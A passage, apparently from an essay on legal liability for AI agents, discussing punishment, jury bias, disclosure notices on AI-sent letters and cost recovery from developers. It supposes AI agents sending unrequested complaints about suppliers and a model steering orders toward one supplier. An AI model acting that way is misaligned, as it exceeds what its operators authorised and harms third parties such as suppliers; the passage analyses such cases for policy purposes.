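Naming the deploying human regardless of who initiated the action works less well for punishment than for compensation. A manager who ordered a complaint she knew to be false deserves a harsher punishment than one who never saw it, and a court can't tell them apart without asking whether the manager or the agent initiated the complaint. The manager who ordered it then has a strong reason to falsify the record. Whatever the rule on compensation, courts and employers will have to examine who initiated the action in cases of crime and personal discipline, which is a good reason to keep the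 evidence where the manager can't change it.

In practice, jurors may also fail to keep liability separate from the question of who had the idea. If they hear that the software chose the act, they may blame the firm less, even after a judge explains that this makes no difference to liability. A court could reduce this risk by deciding whether the firm is liable before it hears evidence about who had the idea, at least where the claim doesn't depend on intent or knowledge.

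Outsiders such as the regulator don't need the whole log. A short notice on the letter would be enough if it made clear whether a person had reviewed the message. "Written with AI" is not very informative, because a person may have ordered the letter and checked every word. "Sent by an AI agent; no person reviewed this message" would give the regulator a reason to contact the firm before opening an investigation. For the California comments, it matters more whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them than whether AI wrote them.

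Keeping liability with "the human" also leaves open which company should ultimately pay. Suppose the same model writes unrequested complaints about suppliers at 60 firms. Each firm could have restricted its agent's email, so the injured suppliers can reasonably claim from the firms first. But only the developer can fix the model, and it has less reason to do so if the firms always bear the whole cost. The firms should be able to recover part of the money from the developer when their combined records show a common cause. Contract terms that make the customer "solely responsible" would make this harder, as would records that don't name the model.

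None of this does much to correct the lean towards supplier A. The firms got good boxes at a fair price, so they have no loss to claim for. Supplier B has lost $400 million in orders but can't identify any particular order it should have won. Unless somebody collects the records of many firms or tests the model directly, B will probably conclude that its customers prefer A.
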